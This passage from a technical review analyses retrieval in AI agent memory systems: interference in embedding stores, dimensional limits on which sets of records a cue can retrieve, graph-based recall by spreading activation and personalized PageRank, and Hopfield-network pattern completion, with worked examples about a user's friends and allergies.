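The results in *The Geometry of Forgetting* do not fit Barman and colleagues' claim that the effective dimension of a store's embeddings, rather than their length, determines how badly it suffers from interference. The three embedding models they used produce vectors of 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers, but all had effective dimensions of about 16. The table shows the share of facts that ranked first in retrieval when sentences from the same articles were added as competitors.

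| Embedding | Effective dimension | Added competitors | Facts retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large, all 1,024 numbers | 16.3 | 40,000 | 99.8% |
| BGE-large, reduced to 64 numbers | not reported | 40,000 | 81.4% |
| MiniLM, all 384 numbers | 15.7 | 0 | 26.8% |
| MiniLM, all 384 numbers | 15.7 | 40,000 | 0.0% |

BGE-large retrieved nearly everything and MiniLM retrieved nothing, although the two models have almost the same effective dimension. MiniLM was already failing to retrieve most facts before the experimenters added any competing memories, so something besides crowding contributed to its failures.

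How to measure effective dimension is also unsettled. In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman and colleagues put the effective dimension of BGE-large at 158 by the same formula, and at 10.6 by a method that uses only each record's close neighbours. They explain that the earlier figure came from embeddings they had already compressed. They reasonably prefer the local figure, because competition happens among close neighbours. But they also place the danger zone below about 100, which includes the local figure and excludes 158.

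### Five kinds of memory compared

An obvious objection is that these results come from one simple design. Barman and colleagues therefore tested five.

| Kind of memory | How it finds a fact | Effect of more competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector database | Cosine similarity | b = 0.440 with 10,000 competitors |
| Graph | Links between similar records | b = 0.478 with 10,000 competitors |
| Context window | A language model reads all the facts | Nearly perfect below 100 competitors, near zero above 200 |
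| Model weights | A language model answers from its training | Accuracy falls from 100% with under 50 similar facts to 11.3% with over 1,000 |
| Text files | Keyword search, then a language model reranks 50 results | b = 0.000 |

They interpret this as a trade-off in which only keyword search avoids forgetting, and it does so by giving up search by meaning. As evidence of that loss, they report that keyword search agreed with embedding search on only 15.5% of queries. This measure counts every disagreement against keyword search, including any where it found the better record.

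The researchers set the age factor to make the vector database match their earlier exponent of 0.460, so the 0.440 does not independently confirm it. The context-window and weights tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024, and current models would probably not collapse at 200 facts.

The paper also reports that lengthening each embedding with zeros left forgetting unchanged, but its published figures give an exponent of 0.831 for the original 1,024 numbers and 0.308 after padding to 4,096. Adding zeros cannot change a cosine similarity, so the simulated noise probably spread into the added positions and did less harm there, which again shows how much the results depend on the noise.

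### What the theorem covers

Barman and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the chance of retrieving a record falls to zero as the store grows. The system has to turn the cue and the record into vectors separately and rank records by how well the vectors align. New records also need some chance, however small, of landing near any old one, and records have to keep accumulating without limit. The last condition fails if the system deletes old records as fast as it adds new ones.

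The theorem proves that forgetting happens but not how fast, a limitation noted in the paper. The speed depends on μ, which in the paper's model shrinks roughly as r^d, where r is the radius within which a record can compete and d is the local dimension. With d = 10, halving the radius cuts μ by a factor of about a thousand. A more precise cue could therefore keep a record retrievable for a very long time.

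The theorem does not apply to exact records. If the system keeps a field for Maya's allergies and reads it whenever it plans a meal for her, no other record can be retrieved in its place. The difficulty is that someone has to decide in advance that allergies deserve a field, just as someone has to choose what goes into an always-visible profile.

Keyword search ranks records by shared words rather than meaning, so records with similar wording can still crowd out the right one. In the dinner example, it also ranked the allergy record last, because every record mentioned Maya.

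The proof covers only comparisons between separately made vectors, so it does not apply to a reranker that reads the question and a record together. Such a reranker should be good at moving up a record that narrowly missed the top results, because the right record does match the question in these cases. In Shi's tests it did not, and rerankers made results worse. But a reranker can only reorder what an earlier search has found. Many production systems combine keyword search, embeddings and reranking, which Barman and colleagues did not test together.

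### Close neighbours matter more than sheer numbers

A more realistic test suggests that a store can grow a lot without much harm, as long as the new records are different enough. In *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) started from 50 travel-planning scenarios in which a user's preference had changed. They kept the question and the right answer fixed and varied the other memories, adding harmless records in some versions and, in others, repeating the old history or adding a conflicting value for the same preference. The search returned three records.

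Harmless growth had limited and irregular effects. Repetition and conflict made the agent much less likely to adopt the new preference, although the researchers added at most eight such records in this comparison. Keyword search suffered most from repeated wording and direct conflict, and embedding search from crowding by related memories. In terms of the formula, μ is close to zero for an unrelated record and may be close to 1 for a near-copy. (Outdated versions of a fact are often near-copies of the current one.)

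Crowding is worst when all the stored memories are about the same subject. *FormBench* (2026) tests searches through patents for chemical formulations, where passages differ in small but important details. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the larger embedding model in the InMind tests, ranked the right passage first for only 0.3% of queries. Its embeddings captured the subject, but nearly every passage got a similar score.

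The researchers trained open models on pairs of passages that look alike but do not match. These models separated the scores better, by 0.177 to 0.206, compared with 0.096 for OpenAI's model. So the amount of crowding depends partly on what an embedding model has learned to tell apart, and a model trained on general web text may be a poor choice for an agent that works on one narrow subject.

### Recognizing a word that was never on the list

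Similarity can also make a system treat something as stored when it is not. Psychologists use the Deese–Roediger–McDermott test to study this in people. Participants study a list such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", and about 55% later claim to remember "sleep", which was not on it. A word like "sleep" is called a *lure*.

Barman and colleagues ran the 24 published lists through BGE-large. They counted a word as "studied" if its similarity reached 0.82, the threshold at which the system rejected every unrelated word. The system still accepted 14 of the 24 lures (0.583), including "sleep" at 0.821.

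A threshold of 0.9 would have avoided the error in the published examples by accepting the studied words and rejecting the lures. Each studied word scored 1.000 because the store contained that exact word, while the lures scored between 0.819 and 0.835.

The claim that no threshold works applies to a different set-up in *The Price of Meaning*, where the system compares every word with one shared cue, the average of the whole list. Suppose three studied words score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86 against that cue, and the lure's vector is the average of their vectors. With this kind of score, the average of several vectors gets the average of their scores, so the lure scores 0.88. A threshold must be 0.86 or lower to accept all three studied words, so it also accepts the lure.

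Real lures are only approximately averages. Barman and colleagues show that a lure is still accepted if the studied words clear the threshold by more than the approximation error, and they report that this error was small enough for all 24 lures. With the shared cue, a threshold of 0.864 again accepted 14 lures. Their theorem implies that, to reject the other ten, it must also have rejected some studied words or accepted them very narrowly.

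A language model with the list in its context rejected every lure, since it could check the actual words. Most agents have a similar safeguard because their searches return only the text of stored records. (A memory that rebuilds records from fragments can produce blends, which is a separate problem.) But a system that relies on the similarity score alone can make mistakes. For example, it might skip the new fact "Maya is allergic to peanuts" because it scores as a duplicate of several old records about Maya's snacks.

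Thresholds also cause problems in ordinary retrieval. In *PersistBench* (2026), raising the minimum cosine similarity from 0 to 60% cut the rate at which irrelevant memories spoiled answers from 50% to 0%, but on questions where a memory would have helped, it raised the failure rate from 20% to 97%.

### Sets of records that no question can retrieve

So far the problem has been similar records outranking the one needed. Many questions need several records at once, and researchers also disagree about whether embeddings have enough dimensions to return every possible combination.

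Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, so that every record is a point on a circle, and four records sit at north, east, south and west. A cue is also a point on the circle, and a search returns the two records closest to it. It can return north and east, or east and south, but never north and south, because east or west is always closer to the cue than one of them. Moving the four points around the circle does not help, because some pair will always have the other two records between them, one on each side.

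In August 2025, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, extended this to higher dimensions. They require every wanted record to beat every unwanted one by at least 2γ, where γ is a safety margin. If some cue can retrieve each possible set of k records from a store of n, then the number of dimensions d must satisfy

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

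where C(n, k) is the number of different sets. The reason is that cues for different sets must be at least 2γ apart, and only so many points that far apart fit into a space of d dimensions. For pairs from 1,000 records, C(n, k) is 499,500. With γ = 0.1, the bound is 13.1 / 2.4, or about 5.5, so at least six dimensions. For a million records, the minimum is 52 dimensions for sets of 10 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

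They also built a test called LIMIT. It contains 50,000 short texts, each listing what one person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?" Exactly two texts answer each question. All the answers come from the same 46 texts, which can form 1,035 pairs, so the questions cover almost every pair.

The questions are trivial for a person, yet leading embedding models struggled to rank 20% of the right texts in their top 100 results. Keyword search was nearly perfect. But when the researchers cut the store to the 46 relevant texts and replaced the items in them with synonyms, the score for keyword search fell by more than 89%, while one embedding model's score fell by 38.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered every question correctly when given all the questions and the 46 original texts together.

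### Why the number of dimensions is probably not to blame

One result from Weller and colleagues casts doubt on their own explanation that the failures on LIMIT come largely from limited dimensions. When they adjusted the vectors directly, without a language model, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 texts, but models with over 1,000 dimensions failed on the same texts.

*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, March 2026) replied that dimension alone cannot explain the results, because 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to retrieve any set of k records, or five dimensions for any pair. The construction, which dates from 1985, gives each record its own number t and, for pairs, the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). A cue then acts as a polynomial of degree four, which can cross zero up to four times, enough to be positive at any two chosen records and negative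 at all the others.

This arrangement is useless in practice because the wanted and unwanted records get almost identical scores. For 1,000 records, the guaranteed margin between their scores is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which small rounding errors would erase.

In May 2026, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues at MIT proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that on the order of k × log(n/k) dimensions are both necessary and sufficient for a robust arrangement with the best possible margin, where n is the number of records in the store and k is the size of the set to be retrieved. Because of the logarithm, the requirement grows slowly with the size of the store. For sets of 10, going from a million records to a billion raises it by only about 60%.

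They also showed that for sets of size k, the best possible margin is about 1/(2√k), however many dimensions there are. For sets of 1,000, that is about 0.016. The figure of 3,296 dimensions assumes a margin of 0.1, which is therefore impossible with any number of dimensions.

The number of dimensions needed also depends on the training method. When Weller and colleagues adjusted vectors directly, that number kept rising as they added records. Bangachev and colleagues reproduced this with the same training objective, then switched to another, the sigmoid loss. The number needed dropped to nearly the theoretical minimum of five and hardly changed as they added records. They did not test this on models that read text.

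The two mathematical results are compatible. Weller and colleagues show that for any fixed number of dimensions, a large enough store has combinations of records that no cue can retrieve. The MIT group shows that the number of dimensions needed grows slowly with the size of the store. For an agent that needs ten records out of 10,000, the lower bound is 33 dimensions, so its store is well below the size at which the limit would obviously matter.

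### Good cues exist, but models do not find them

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why trained models still fail. They kept the stored vectors fixed and used the known answers to calculate the best cue vector they could find for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these cues retrieved at least 95% of the right texts. The cues that embedding models produced from the questions rarely retrieved more than 50%, and often retrieved less than 25%.

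So there is usually a query vector that would retrieve the right answer from the store, but the model fails to produce it from the question. The 95% is an optimistic upper limit, because the calculation starts from the answers, which no real search could do. But it does show that the arrangement of the stored vectors was not what limited these models.

More training did not close the gap. Wikum and colleagues trained Qwen3-Embedding-4B on LIMIT until it answered every training question perfectly. It then retrieved only 6.8% of the right texts for new questions, even though all of those texts had appeared in training. It had apparently memorized the answers without learning how a question about apples relates to a text that mentions them. They also constructed an artificial task on which a class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to beat chance, though they concede that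 the task may not resemble real searches.

A model that keeps several vectors for each text, typically one per word or word fragment, did far better. It compares each part of the question with the best-matching part of the text, so "apples" can match "apples" even in a long list of other things. After training, such a model retrieved 99.8% of the right texts for new LIMIT questions. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) prove that for some tasks a single vector would have to be exponentially large, while several vectors of manageable size are enough.

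This favours short records in agent memory. A single vector for a whole conversation has to represent dozens of facts, much like the vector for a LIMIT text, and any one fact may have little influence on it. Storing each fact separately should make it easier to find, but it also creates more records that compete with one another.

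## When recall follows links between memories

Storing each fact as its own record also splits up facts that belong together. Suppose a user asks an assistant, "What should I bring to book club?" The assistant has stored two relevant records, "Book club is at Tom's this month" and "Tom's daughter is allergic to sesame". The question closely resembles the first record but shares only the word "to" with the second. Anyone who knew both facts would connect book club to Tom, and Tom to the allergy. Many memory systems store links between records so that a search can follow the same connections.

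### Turning a store into a graph

A store with links is a *graph*, and the items it links are *nodes*. Systems differ in what they use as nodes. In *HippoRAG* (2024), a language model breaks each passage into short statements such as "Tom hosts book club", and the noun phrases become nodes. *SYNAPSE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps every turn of a conversation as a node and adds nodes for the people, preferences and ideas that a language model picks out every five turns. *HINDSIGHT IS 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) uses longer nodes, each a retelling of a whole exchange.

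The links vary too. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists links for the order of events, the source of a claim and loose association, among others. Latimer and colleagues' system, Hindsight, links two records if they mention the same person or thing, are close together in time, have similar meanings, or describe a cause and its effect.

A search through a graph usually still begins with similarity. *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the common procedure, in which the system compares the question with the nodes, takes the best matches as starting points and collects what lies near them, typically one link away. If book club and the allergy connect only through Tom, a search that goes one link from book club does not reach the allergy. Following two links may return hundreds of nodes, so the system needs a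 way to rank them.

### Passing activation along the links

SYNAPSE ranks nodes by *spreading activation*, an idea that the psychologists Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus developed in 1975 to describe how thinking of one thing brings related things to mind. Each node has a number, its activation. The starting nodes get theirs from how well they match the question, and at every step each node passes some of its activation to its neighbours:

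aᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) × aᵢ(t) + Σⱼ S × wⱼᵢ × aⱼ(t) / fan(j)

Here aᵢ(t) is the activation of node i after t steps, and the first term is the part that the node keeps. The sum adds the activation arriving from every node j that links to i. The decay rate δ is the share of its activation that a node loses at each step. The spreading factor S scales what nodes pass on, and wⱼᵢ is the strength of the link from j to i. fan(j) is the number of links leading out of j, which share j's activation between them.

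In the book-club example, let book club start at 1, let S be 0.5 and let every link have strength 1. Book club has two outgoing links, one to Tom and one to the novel the group is reading. What reaches the allergy depends on how much else the store links to Tom:

| Links leading out of Tom | Tom receives | The allergy receives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.0625 |
| 20 | 1 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.00625 |

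With twenty links, the nineteen other things connected to Tom, such as his bike and his new job, also get 0.00625 each. If the search can return only five of the twenty and breaks ties at random, it has a one in four chance of returning the allergy. The chance is that low only because the user has talked about Tom a lot.

A second cue can break the tie. Pattichis and Dovrolis (2026) propose a memory with nearly the same rule in *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems*, though they have not yet tested its retrieval. They point out that everything the question names starts spreading activation at the same time, so a node that several cues reach will stand out. If the user had asked about snacks, and the snacks node had four links, one of them to the allergy, the allergy would get 0.125 from that node, twenty times what it got through Tom.

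### Personalized PageRank

HippoRAG uses a different rule, *personalized PageRank*, a variant of the algorithm that Google originally used to rank web pages. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) describes it as a random walk with regular restarts. Imagine someone who wanders through the graph, picks a link at random at each node, and every so often jumps back to the start. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. The system finds the scores by repeating this calculation until they settle:

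pᵢ(t+1) = α × sᵢ + (1 − α) × Σⱼ pⱼ(t) × wⱼᵢ / Wⱼ

Here, pᵢ is the score of node i, α is the chance of jumping back, sᵢ is the share of those jumps that land on node i, and Wⱼ is the total strength of the links leading out of node j. In HippoRAG, the walker jumps back only to nodes that match the question.

Suppose that α is 0.5 in the book-club graph and that the walker also jumps back from any node with no outgoing links. Book club then scores 0.615 and Tom scores 0.154. The allergy scores 0.038 if Tom has two links and 0.0038 if he has twenty. Spreading activation gave the same proportions relative to book club, because both rules divide what leaves a node among its links. Switching from one rule to the other will therefore probably not fix the problem with Tom.

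HippoRAG's successor, HippoRAG 2, keeps personalized PageRank. According to *From RAG to Memory* (2025), it also ties the graph more closely to the original passages and uses a language model during the search.

### How hubs drain and capture recall

A node with many links is a *hub*. In a personal assistant's memory, the hubs are likely to be the user's partner, employer and home town, and many questions start from these nodes.

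Dividing a hub's activation among its links leaves less for each link, as the table shows. The division imitates the *fan effect*, which Pattichis and Dovrolis trace to a 1974 paper by the psychologist John Anderson. The more facts people have learned about something, the longer they take to retrieve any one of them. The delay in a person is a fraction of a second, but in a search that returns a fixed number of records, the division can leave the needed record out of the results.

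Leaving out the division is worse, though. Tom would then receive 0.5 and each of his twenty neighbours 0.25. The neighbours' total would be 5, although the search started with 1, and facts about Tom would fill the results. When Jiang and colleagues removed the division from SYNAPSE, its average F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) fell from 40.5 to 36.1 on LoCoMo.

The division also doesn't stop a hub from collecting activation, because it limits only what leaves a node. Suppose a search starts from eight messages about past book clubs, each with an activation of 1 and two links, one of which leads to Tom. Tom receives 8 × 0.25 = 2, twice the activation of any message that matched the question.

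Jiang and colleagues give an example of this. The question is "What color was John's jacket?", and the store contains the answer in a message about John putting on a green jacket and leaving for the airport. The trip to the airport was a hub and scored 0.85. SYNAPSE also has a step called *lateral inhibition*, in which the most active nodes lower the scores of weaker ones, and this reduced the jacket's score to 0.11, just below the cut-off of 0.12. An ordinary similarity search would probably have found the message, since the question names both John and the jacket.

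Hindsight avoids adding activation up. A node takes only the largest amount that any one neighbour offers it:

aᵢ(t+1) = max over j of [aⱼ(t) × wⱼᵢ × δ × μ]

Here δ is the fraction of activation that survives each link, and μ is a multiplier that favours links of cause and identity. The rule doesn't divide activation among links, so Tom's many links no longer reduce what reaches the allergy, and eight messages give Tom no more activation than one would. But all of Tom's neighbours now tie, and a node that two cues reach gets no extra activation from the second. This loses the advantage that Pattichis and Dovrolis describe, so the choice of rule depends on whether hubs or ties cause more problems in a store.

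### Missing links, wrong links and bad starts

Activation can reach only memories that are linked, directly or indirectly, to the starting nodes. If the initial matches are messages about a different club, activation spreads through the wrong part of the graph, and more steps may not help. SYNAPSE lowers this risk by starting from the best matches of both a keyword search and an embedding search.

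Recall often fails because the system never wrote the link it needed. Latimer and colleagues instruct their extraction model to avoid this, using the example "My roommate Emily got married. She works at Google." If the model treats "my roommate" and "Emily" as two people, it still stores both facts, but a later search for where the roommate works may not find Google. A system can also discard a link after writing it, as SYNAPSE can because it keeps at most fifteen incoming links per node.

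Wrong links cause a different kind of error, in which the reader model receives true records that are unrelated to each other. Hindsight decides whether two mentions refer to the same person from the similarity of the names, the other people mentioned nearby and the time between the mentions. If the user has a neighbour and a colleague who are both called Tom, the system may merge them. The search then goes from a record about the book club to one about the allergy of the colleague's daughter, and little in either record would indicate the mistake.

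A chain also breaks if the system has deleted a record in it. *When Retrieval Fails Before It Begins* (2026) studies memory stores with limited space, where a record needed for an answer can look expendable because it does not resemble the question.

The number of steps to search is a compromise between missing relevant records and retrieving irrelevant ones. If every node has ten links, one step reaches 10 nodes, two steps reach up to 100 and three reach up to 1,000. Jiang and colleagues found that SYNAPSE scored 37.7 with two steps, 40.5 with three and 40.1 with four. Nguyen and colleagues warn that uncontrolled expansion fills the context window with irrelevant nodes, which compete with the relevant record for the reader model's attention.

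### Bridge starvation

A search that makes only one pass is the extreme case of stopping too early. *Bridge Starvation*, Qiu's paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, isolates this failure. A question names X, but the answer requires a chain from X to Y to Z. The search finds the record about X but misses the rest of the chain because the question doesn't mention Y. In the book-club example, the missing bridge (Y) is Tom.

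Qiu built a test that varies the chain from two to five links and the surrounding text from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The test records separately whether the search found all the evidence and whether the reader model combined it correctly.

In the repair, a language model reads the results of the first search and writes down one short name, such as "Tom", and the same search runs again with that name. With 128,000 tokens of text, accuracy was 1.00 for chains of two links, 0.90 for three and 0.97 for four. On the chains of three and four links, this was within 3 percentage points of what the reader model achieved when Qiu gave it exactly the right records. The dip at three links is probably due to chance, since each setting had only 30 questions and the difference between 0.90 and 0.97 is two questions.

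At five links, the search found only 75% of the evidence, and the reader model also began to make mistakes in combining it. The repair did not improve results on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions with short texts, where the first search already found the bridge. It also does not address questions that need a tally across many sessions, because those have no single bridge to name.

Qiu's repair uses no graph, and it beat a version of personalized PageRank that used the same reader model and index. Bacellar's *BridgeRAG* also uses no graph, and has a language model score each candidate record against both the question and the bridge already found. Both methods suggest that the second step of a search needs a new cue. A stored link provides that cue in advance, but a language model that has just read "Book club is at Tom's" can infer it, though this takes an extra model call. The stored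 link has an advantage when the bridge is hard to spot in the text or when the agent has to answer quickly.

### What following links added

*RippleMem* combines stored links with a new cue. It stores events with their participants, places and times, and links events that have similar meanings or share these details. After a first search, a language model checks whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, the model picks the most promising records and describes what is missing, such as a guest's food restriction. The system then searches only the neighbours of those records and ranks them by how well they match that description.

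In *HeLa-Mem* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), links change with use. Each time a search returns two records together, the link between them gets stronger, and unused links fade. In the paper's example, a user asks, "Where did you first meet the person who influenced your career choice?" The search finds a message about career advice from Dr. Sarah. The message about meeting her at a conference has a similarity of only 0.35, but the two messages had come up together before, and their link adds 0.36 to its score, bringing it to 0.71. The published settings would give this link a much smaller boost. Multiplying its strength (0.52) by the first message's score (0.82) and the spreading factor (0.1) gives about 0.04, so either other links contributed or the example used different settings.

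HeLa-Mem also reserves a few places in the results for records that it finds through links. These records can't displace the direct matches, so John's green jacket would have stayed in the results. A link can grow only after its two records have been retrieved together, so the method helps less early on, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. It also favours records that the agent already recalls often.

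The table compares each full system with a version that does not follow links. The scores come from different tests and measures, so they can be compared only within a row.

| System | Test and measure | Full system | Without following links |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNAPSE | LoCoMo, F1 | 40.5 | 30.5 |
| RippleMem | LoCoMo, answers judged correct | 87.1% | 83.1% |
| HeLa-Mem | LoCoMo, F1 | 34.7 | 32.2 |
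| Hindsight | LongMemEval, answers judged correct | 83.6% | not tested |

All three systems that were compared with and without following links did better when they followed them. The 4 points RippleMem gained this way account for its whole lead over its strongest competitor, RF-Mem, which scored 83.8% using the same stored records. Removing the description of the missing piece lowered RippleMem's score by 2.8 points, even though it could still look at just as many neighbouring memories.

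Latimer and colleagues report much larger gains for Hindsight. The same small model scored 39.0% on LongMemEval when it read the whole history, and Hindsight reached 91.4% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro writing the answers. But they never tested Hindsight with only the link search switched off, so its contribution is unknown and may be less than the design suggests. Hindsight merges its link search with searches by meaning, keyword and date, and a record gets 1 / (60 + rank) points from each search that finds it. A record that only the link search finds, in first place, gets 1/61, or 0.0164. A record in 50th place in two of the searches gets 2/110, or 0.0182, and ranks above it. A reranker then reorders the list, and it would probably place the sesame allergy record low because it hardly matches the question.

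SYNAPSE's averages need a correction. Jiang and colleagues weight them as if LoCoMo had 841 multi-hop questions, which combine several pieces of evidence, and 282 single-hop questions. Zhu and colleagues reverse these counts, and RippleMem's averages fit the reversed counts. With this change, SYNAPSE's average rises from 40.5 to 45.3. SYNAPSE still leads the next-best system, Zep, by about one point, but removing the division among links lowers its average by 2.7 points instead of 4.4.

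There is surprisingly little evidence that links help most with multi-hop questions, where one would expect the largest benefit. Removing SYNAPSE's graph lowered its score on multi-hop questions only from 35.7 to 35.2, but lowered its score on questions about time from 50.1 to 25.4. Without spreading activation, HeLa-Mem lost about 2 points on every type of question. RippleMem answered 77.7% of the multi-hop questions correctly, slightly less than SimpleMem, which does not follow links.

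LoCoMo may be too small to show the benefit of following links. Its conversations average about 300 turns, and SYNAPSE returns 30 nodes per question, so a similarity search that also returned 30 might retrieve much of a chain by chance. That would fit Qiu's finding that bridge starvation did not occur in short texts. Better evidence for links comes from the questions least similar to their supporting records (cosine similarity below 0.3). On those, SYNAPSE's score was only 7.4% lower than on all questions, while A-Mem's was 56.3% lower.

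Gains of a few points can also come from much simpler changes. Hu and colleagues took a system without a graph and added summaries, facts and keywords to the text it searches to find each session. On the longer version of LongMemEval, this raised the share of needed sessions in the top five results from 71.1% to 76.9%. They describe earlier findings on graph memory as inconsistent, partly because papers that compare a graph with a plain store often change several other things at once.

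### Connections that nobody wrote down

Following links would help with the sesame allergy because the store contains both facts it needs: where book club meets and that Tom's daughter has an allergy. It would not help with the macaron request unless the system had itself added the fact that macarons contain almonds, which the user never mentioned. The store may have one node for macarons and another for the user's tree-nut allergy, but without that fact there is no link between them for spreading activation or personalized PageRank to follow. This probably explains why HippoRAG 2 did no better than plain retrieval on the indirect questions in InMind.

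Naming a bridge between searches has the same limit if the model relies on what it has just read. The model can copy "Tom" from the first search result, but a search for macaron recipes may return nothing that mentions nuts, so the model would again have to guess the connection.

A system can write some of this knowledge into the graph when it stores a record. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a user asks whether Caroline is likely to own books by Dr. Seuss. The search goes from Caroline to the classic books she collects, and from there to Dr. Seuss. The second link is mostly general knowledge, and the search works because that link is already in the graph.

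A developer could go further and load an encyclopedia of ingredients and drug interactions into the graph. Almonds would then link macarons to the nut allergy, but sugar and eggs would also link them to every cake the user has mentioned, and sugar would be a much bigger hub than Tom.

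## When a memory is rebuilt from a fragment

A search that follows links can get from book club to Tom, and from Tom to his daughter's sesame allergy. But suppose the system shortened the allergy record to "Tom's daughter has a food allergy" when saving it. The user asks what to avoid bringing, and the assistant replies, "Avoid nuts, since Tom's daughter is allergic to them." The specific food was missing from the record, and the reader model filled in nuts, probably because nut allergies are common. The user leaves the cashews at home and brings hummus, which contains sesame paste.

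Psychologists call the recovery of a whole memory from part of it *pattern completion*. A few artificial memories compute the whole from stored patterns. In most agents, the reader model instead fills in the rest by writing whatever plausibly fits the fragment.

### How a Hopfield network completes a pattern

The best-known model of pattern completion is a network that the physicist John Hopfield published in 1982. Each of its N units is either +1 or −1, and a memory is a pattern of values across all of them. In the toy network below, eight units stand for features of an occasion. The network stores two patterns, and the cue is the dinner pattern with one feature wrong.

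| Unit | Dinner with Maya | Book club | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Evening | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Cooking | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Maya | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Tom | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Novel | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Office | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Morning | −1 | −1 | −1 |

To store the patterns, the network sets a weight between every two units. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, gives the rule, which multiplies the two units' values in each pattern and adds up the results:

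Wᵢⱼ = Σ ξᵢ × ξⱼ

Here ξᵢ is the value of unit i in a pattern, and the sum runs over all stored patterns. Cooking and Maya have the same value in both patterns, so the weight between them is 1 + 1 = 2. Cooking and Tom have opposite values in both, which gives −2. Cooking and evening match in one pattern and differ in the other, which gives 0. No unit has a connection to itself.

To recall a pattern, the network starts from the cue and updates one unit at a time:

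xᵢ ← sign(hᵢ), where hᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ × xⱼ

The cooking unit has non-zero weights only with Maya, Tom and the novel, so its h is 2×1 + (−2)×(−1) + (−2)×(−1) = 6. That is positive, so cooking changes to +1. The other units don't change, and the network has recovered the whole memory of the dinner.

Hopfield also defined an energy for each state of the network:

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ × xᵢ × xⱼ

The energy is −12 for the cue and −24 for the dinner. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025) shows why the energy never rises. Updating unit i changes the energy by −(new value − old value) × hᵢ. If the unit changes, the difference in brackets has the same sign as hᵢ, so the energy falls. The network has a finite number of states, so it must eventually reach one that no update would change.

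That guarantees only that the network will reach some stable state. It will do so even from a cue unrelated to either occasion, much as a top-k search returns k records for any question.

### Capacity and false memories

A Hopfield network can hold about 0.14 random patterns per unit, or roughly 140 patterns in a network of 1,000 units. Below that limit, according to Scardecchia, the recalled pattern still differs from the stored one in about 1% to 2% of its units. Above it, the network can't retrieve any of its patterns. The network adds every pattern into the same weights instead of keeping separate records as a memory store does, so each new pattern disturbs all the old ones.

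The number of patterns a network can store depends on the storage rule. Pham cites a proof that the best possible weights could hold up to 2 random patterns per unit. But overlapping patterns interfere with each other more than random ones do, and one user's memories of dinners with friends overlap a great deal.

Some stable states are not memories. Reversing every unit leaves the energy unchanged, so the opposite of the dinner, a morning at the office with Tom and a novel but no friends, is as stable as the dinner. Other false states combine an odd number of stored patterns, with each unit taking the value it has in most of them. Suppose that Maya came to the first and second of three dinners, the host served fish at the second and third, and it rained during the first and third. In the combined state, Maya has fish on a rainy evening. Each pair of these details occurred together once, but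 no dinner had all three.

When the patterns are random, a mixture of three matches each one on 75% of the units, because the mixture differs from a pattern only where the other two both disagree with that pattern. A false memory of this kind can therefore pass many spot checks.

Researchers long treated stable states that a network had never stored as defects. Pham describes recent work in which overloaded networks, given patterns with a common structure, formed new stable states close to realistic examples they had never stored. This is useful in a system meant to generalize, but a record of what a user said shouldn't contain plausible statements the user never made.

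### The modern version and attention

Modern Hopfield networks keep the stored patterns separate instead of adding them into one set of weights. Their capacity can grow exponentially with the number of units. They also work with ordinary embeddings, using this update:

new state = Xᵀ × softmax(β × X × state)

X is a table with one record's embedding in each row, and multiplying it by the current state gives each record's similarity to that state. The softmax turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1, and Xᵀ adds the records together in those proportions. With two records whose similarities are s₁ and s₂, the first gets a weight of

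1 / (1 + e^(−β × (s₁ − s₂)))

The constant β controls how strongly the update favours the closest match. For similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, the weights are:

| β | Weight of first record | Weight of second record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

At β = 1, the new state is a blend of both records, and at β = 50 it is almost exactly the first one. A high β avoids blends, but the network then settles on the closest record even if it is the wrong one. In the dinner example, the network would have settled on Maya's taste for noodles.

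The same formula describes *attention*, the operation language models use to combine information from different parts of their context. Attention compares each token's query with a key for every token available to it, and the resulting weights determine how much of each value the token takes in. Pham points out two differences. In a Hopfield network, the stored patterns serve as both keys and values, and the query changes as the network settles. A language model learns separate keys and values and runs many attention operations in every layer, so we can't predict from the formula alone whether the model will mix up two records in an answer.

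Few agent memories contain a Hopfield component. *SuperLocalMemory V3* (2026) presents Hopfield networks as a theoretical basis for its design but acknowledges that the system it evaluates has none. The next version, *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (Bhardwaj, 2026), adds a modern Hopfield network as one of seven searches whose rankings the system merges. The Hopfield search has a weight of 0.8, compared with 1.2 for similarity search.

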